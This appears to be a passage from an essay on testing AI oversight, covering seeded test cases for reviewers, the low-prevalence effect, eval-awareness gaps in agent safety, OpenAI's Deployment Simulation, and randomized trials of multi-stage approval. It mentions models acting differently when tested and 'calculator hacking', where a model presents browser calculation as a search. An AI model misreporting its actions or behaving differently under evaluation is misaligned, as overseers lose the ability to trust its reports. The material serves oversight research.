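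Artificial tests can also make AI systems look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six AI models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The study concerned agents, but a company that seeds cases for automated reviewers should allow for results that make the reviewers look either better or worse than they are.

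To make a realistic bad deletion request, a quality team could copy a real request and attach the restore log of a different database. Some seeded requests should leave out something important, such as another team's use of the records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of clinical notes are especially poor at noticing omissions. It also cites a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, whether the errors were omissions or false statements. The company must also make sure a seeded request can't run if a reviewer approves it.

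#### How rarity affects vigilance

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that people were very poor at detecting extremely rare items across millions of searches in a smartphone app that simulates airport screening. Reading a proposal differs from searching an image, so the effect on approvals may be smaller or larger.

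*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people weren't reliably worse at telling them from other items, but they were much more inclined to answer that no target was there. The effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

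Seeded cases can counteract the problem by making targets seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback only on the extra ones. But when students searched for two letters and the extra displays contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. If a company seeds only broken backups, its reviewers may therefore get no better at spotting a forged authorisation.

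The benefit isn't certain in professional work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms.

If seeding makes reviewers more alert, it also changes what the company is measuring. If 10 of 1,000 real proposals are bad and the company adds 50 more bad ones, reviewers see six times as many bad proposals as before. The catch rate may fall again if the company stops seeding, so it should keep seeding at a steady rate.

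Expectations can affect automated reviewers too. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave an AI model a set of AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to check. When the instructions understated the writer's error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the correct rate, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure, compared with none at the correct rate. Telling reviewers that an agent is very reliable can cause the misses that a company most needs to avoid.

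### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A company can also test its own confidence by forecasting how a new model will behave and checking the forecast after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count the undesired replies to produce the forecast. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model to check it.

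GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% versus 5.4%), but it labelled nearly all of OpenAI's traditional evaluations as tests.

OpenAI studied 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time.

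However, a much simpler forecast did about as well overall. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the simulation for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed substantially, coming closer than the simpler forecast on eight of 11.

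The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The Brier score would penalise this forecast as much as the opposite mistake, forecasting 35.2 when the rate was 1.7. The logarithmic score, which the researchers used, penalises the underestimate about 2.6 times as much as the overestimate.

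The researchers filed their first forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. They published the results for all three versions, so readers can see that the original forecasts did not clearly beat the simpler methods. An approval process should also keep every version of a forecast, with its date.

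Forecasts can match outcomes even when the graders are wrong, because graders who overlook a kind of misbehaviour before release will also overlook it afterwards. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so rare disasters require other tests.

### A trial of the whole proposal

A company could test randomized multi-stage approval on frequent, reversible requests, such as an agent's changes to shared folders. It would sort requests by risk and, within each risk level, assign them at random to one of three processes:

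- **One stage:** one reviewer decides.
- **Several stages:** three reviewers work in a fixed rota, and one approval in ten gets a deeper check on a known schedule.
- **Several stages with random elements:** the number of reviewers and checks is the same, but a draw picks the reviewers and the approvals that get the deeper check.

The second and third processes differ only in their use of chance, so comparing them isolates its effect. The single reviewer should get as much time as the three have together. Otherwise, any benefit of the extra stages might come only from the extra time.

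Afterwards, an auditor should judge every request without knowing which process handled it. Lijo recommends the same kind of blind audit for comparing work done with and without AI. The auditor can run refused requests on a copy of the folders. The company would then compare four results:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| False approvals | Bad requests that passed, as a share of all requests in the group |
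| False refusals | Good requests that failed, as a share of all requests in the group |
| Calibration | Calibration table and logarithmic score for the overseer's final probabilities |
| Delay | Average time to a decision, and the time for the slowest 10% |

The shares should include all requests, not just the approved ones, because the three processes will approve different requests. Otherwise, a strict process could look good by approving only the easiest requests.

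The trial can also test for premature certainty directly. After an overseer approves a seeded request, the company could show them new evidence against it, such as a failed restore, and record how far their probability falls and whether they withdraw the approval.

#### How many requests it needs

To detect a fall in the rate of false approvals from *a* to *b*, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / (*a* − *b*)²

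requests. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 4% to 2%, the answer is about 1,140 requests per group. Comparing all three pairs of groups with a stricter threshold, to keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%, raises it to about 1,520.

Testing whether the randomness itself helps would probably take far more requests. If the random elements reduce false approvals only from 2% to 1.5%, each group needs about 10,800 requests. An agent that makes 200 requests a day would take 162 days to supply all three groups. Each group needs even more requests if those that share a reviewer tend to have similar results.

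The trial would measure averages. Lijo explains why a study that puts each task through only one process can't show how often the process helped. A fall in false approvals from 4% to 2% could mean that the extra stages prevented two per 100 requests and caused none, or that they prevented four and caused two.

The company can still work out whether the average improvement is worth its price. Suppose the extra stages prevent two false approvals per 100 requests, and the delay costs $10 per request. Preventing each false approval then costs $500, but a bad folder change loses the company only $400. At these rates, the extra stages would be worthwhile only for actions where a false approval loses more than $500.

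#### What it could not show about irreversible decisions

The result might not carry over to production deletions or model releases. Reviewers may take more care when $2 million is at stake, or they may be less alert because bad proposals are even rarer. A trial of folder changes also can't reproduce the pressure on an overseer who has doubts about a launch the company has already announced.

A randomized trial on the irreversible decisions themselves would need too many cases. Detecting a fall in false approvals from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 would require about 471,000 decisions per group. A company that releases three models a year could never collect that many, and the releases would differ too much to count as comparable cases. Random assignment would also mean deliberately giving some dangerous decisions the weaker review.

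A company could instead rehearse these decisions by planting a serious fault in the files from past releases and giving them to panels. The company could then measure how often each kind of panel finds the fault and how confident it is when it doesn't. But the panels would know that no launch depended on their answer.
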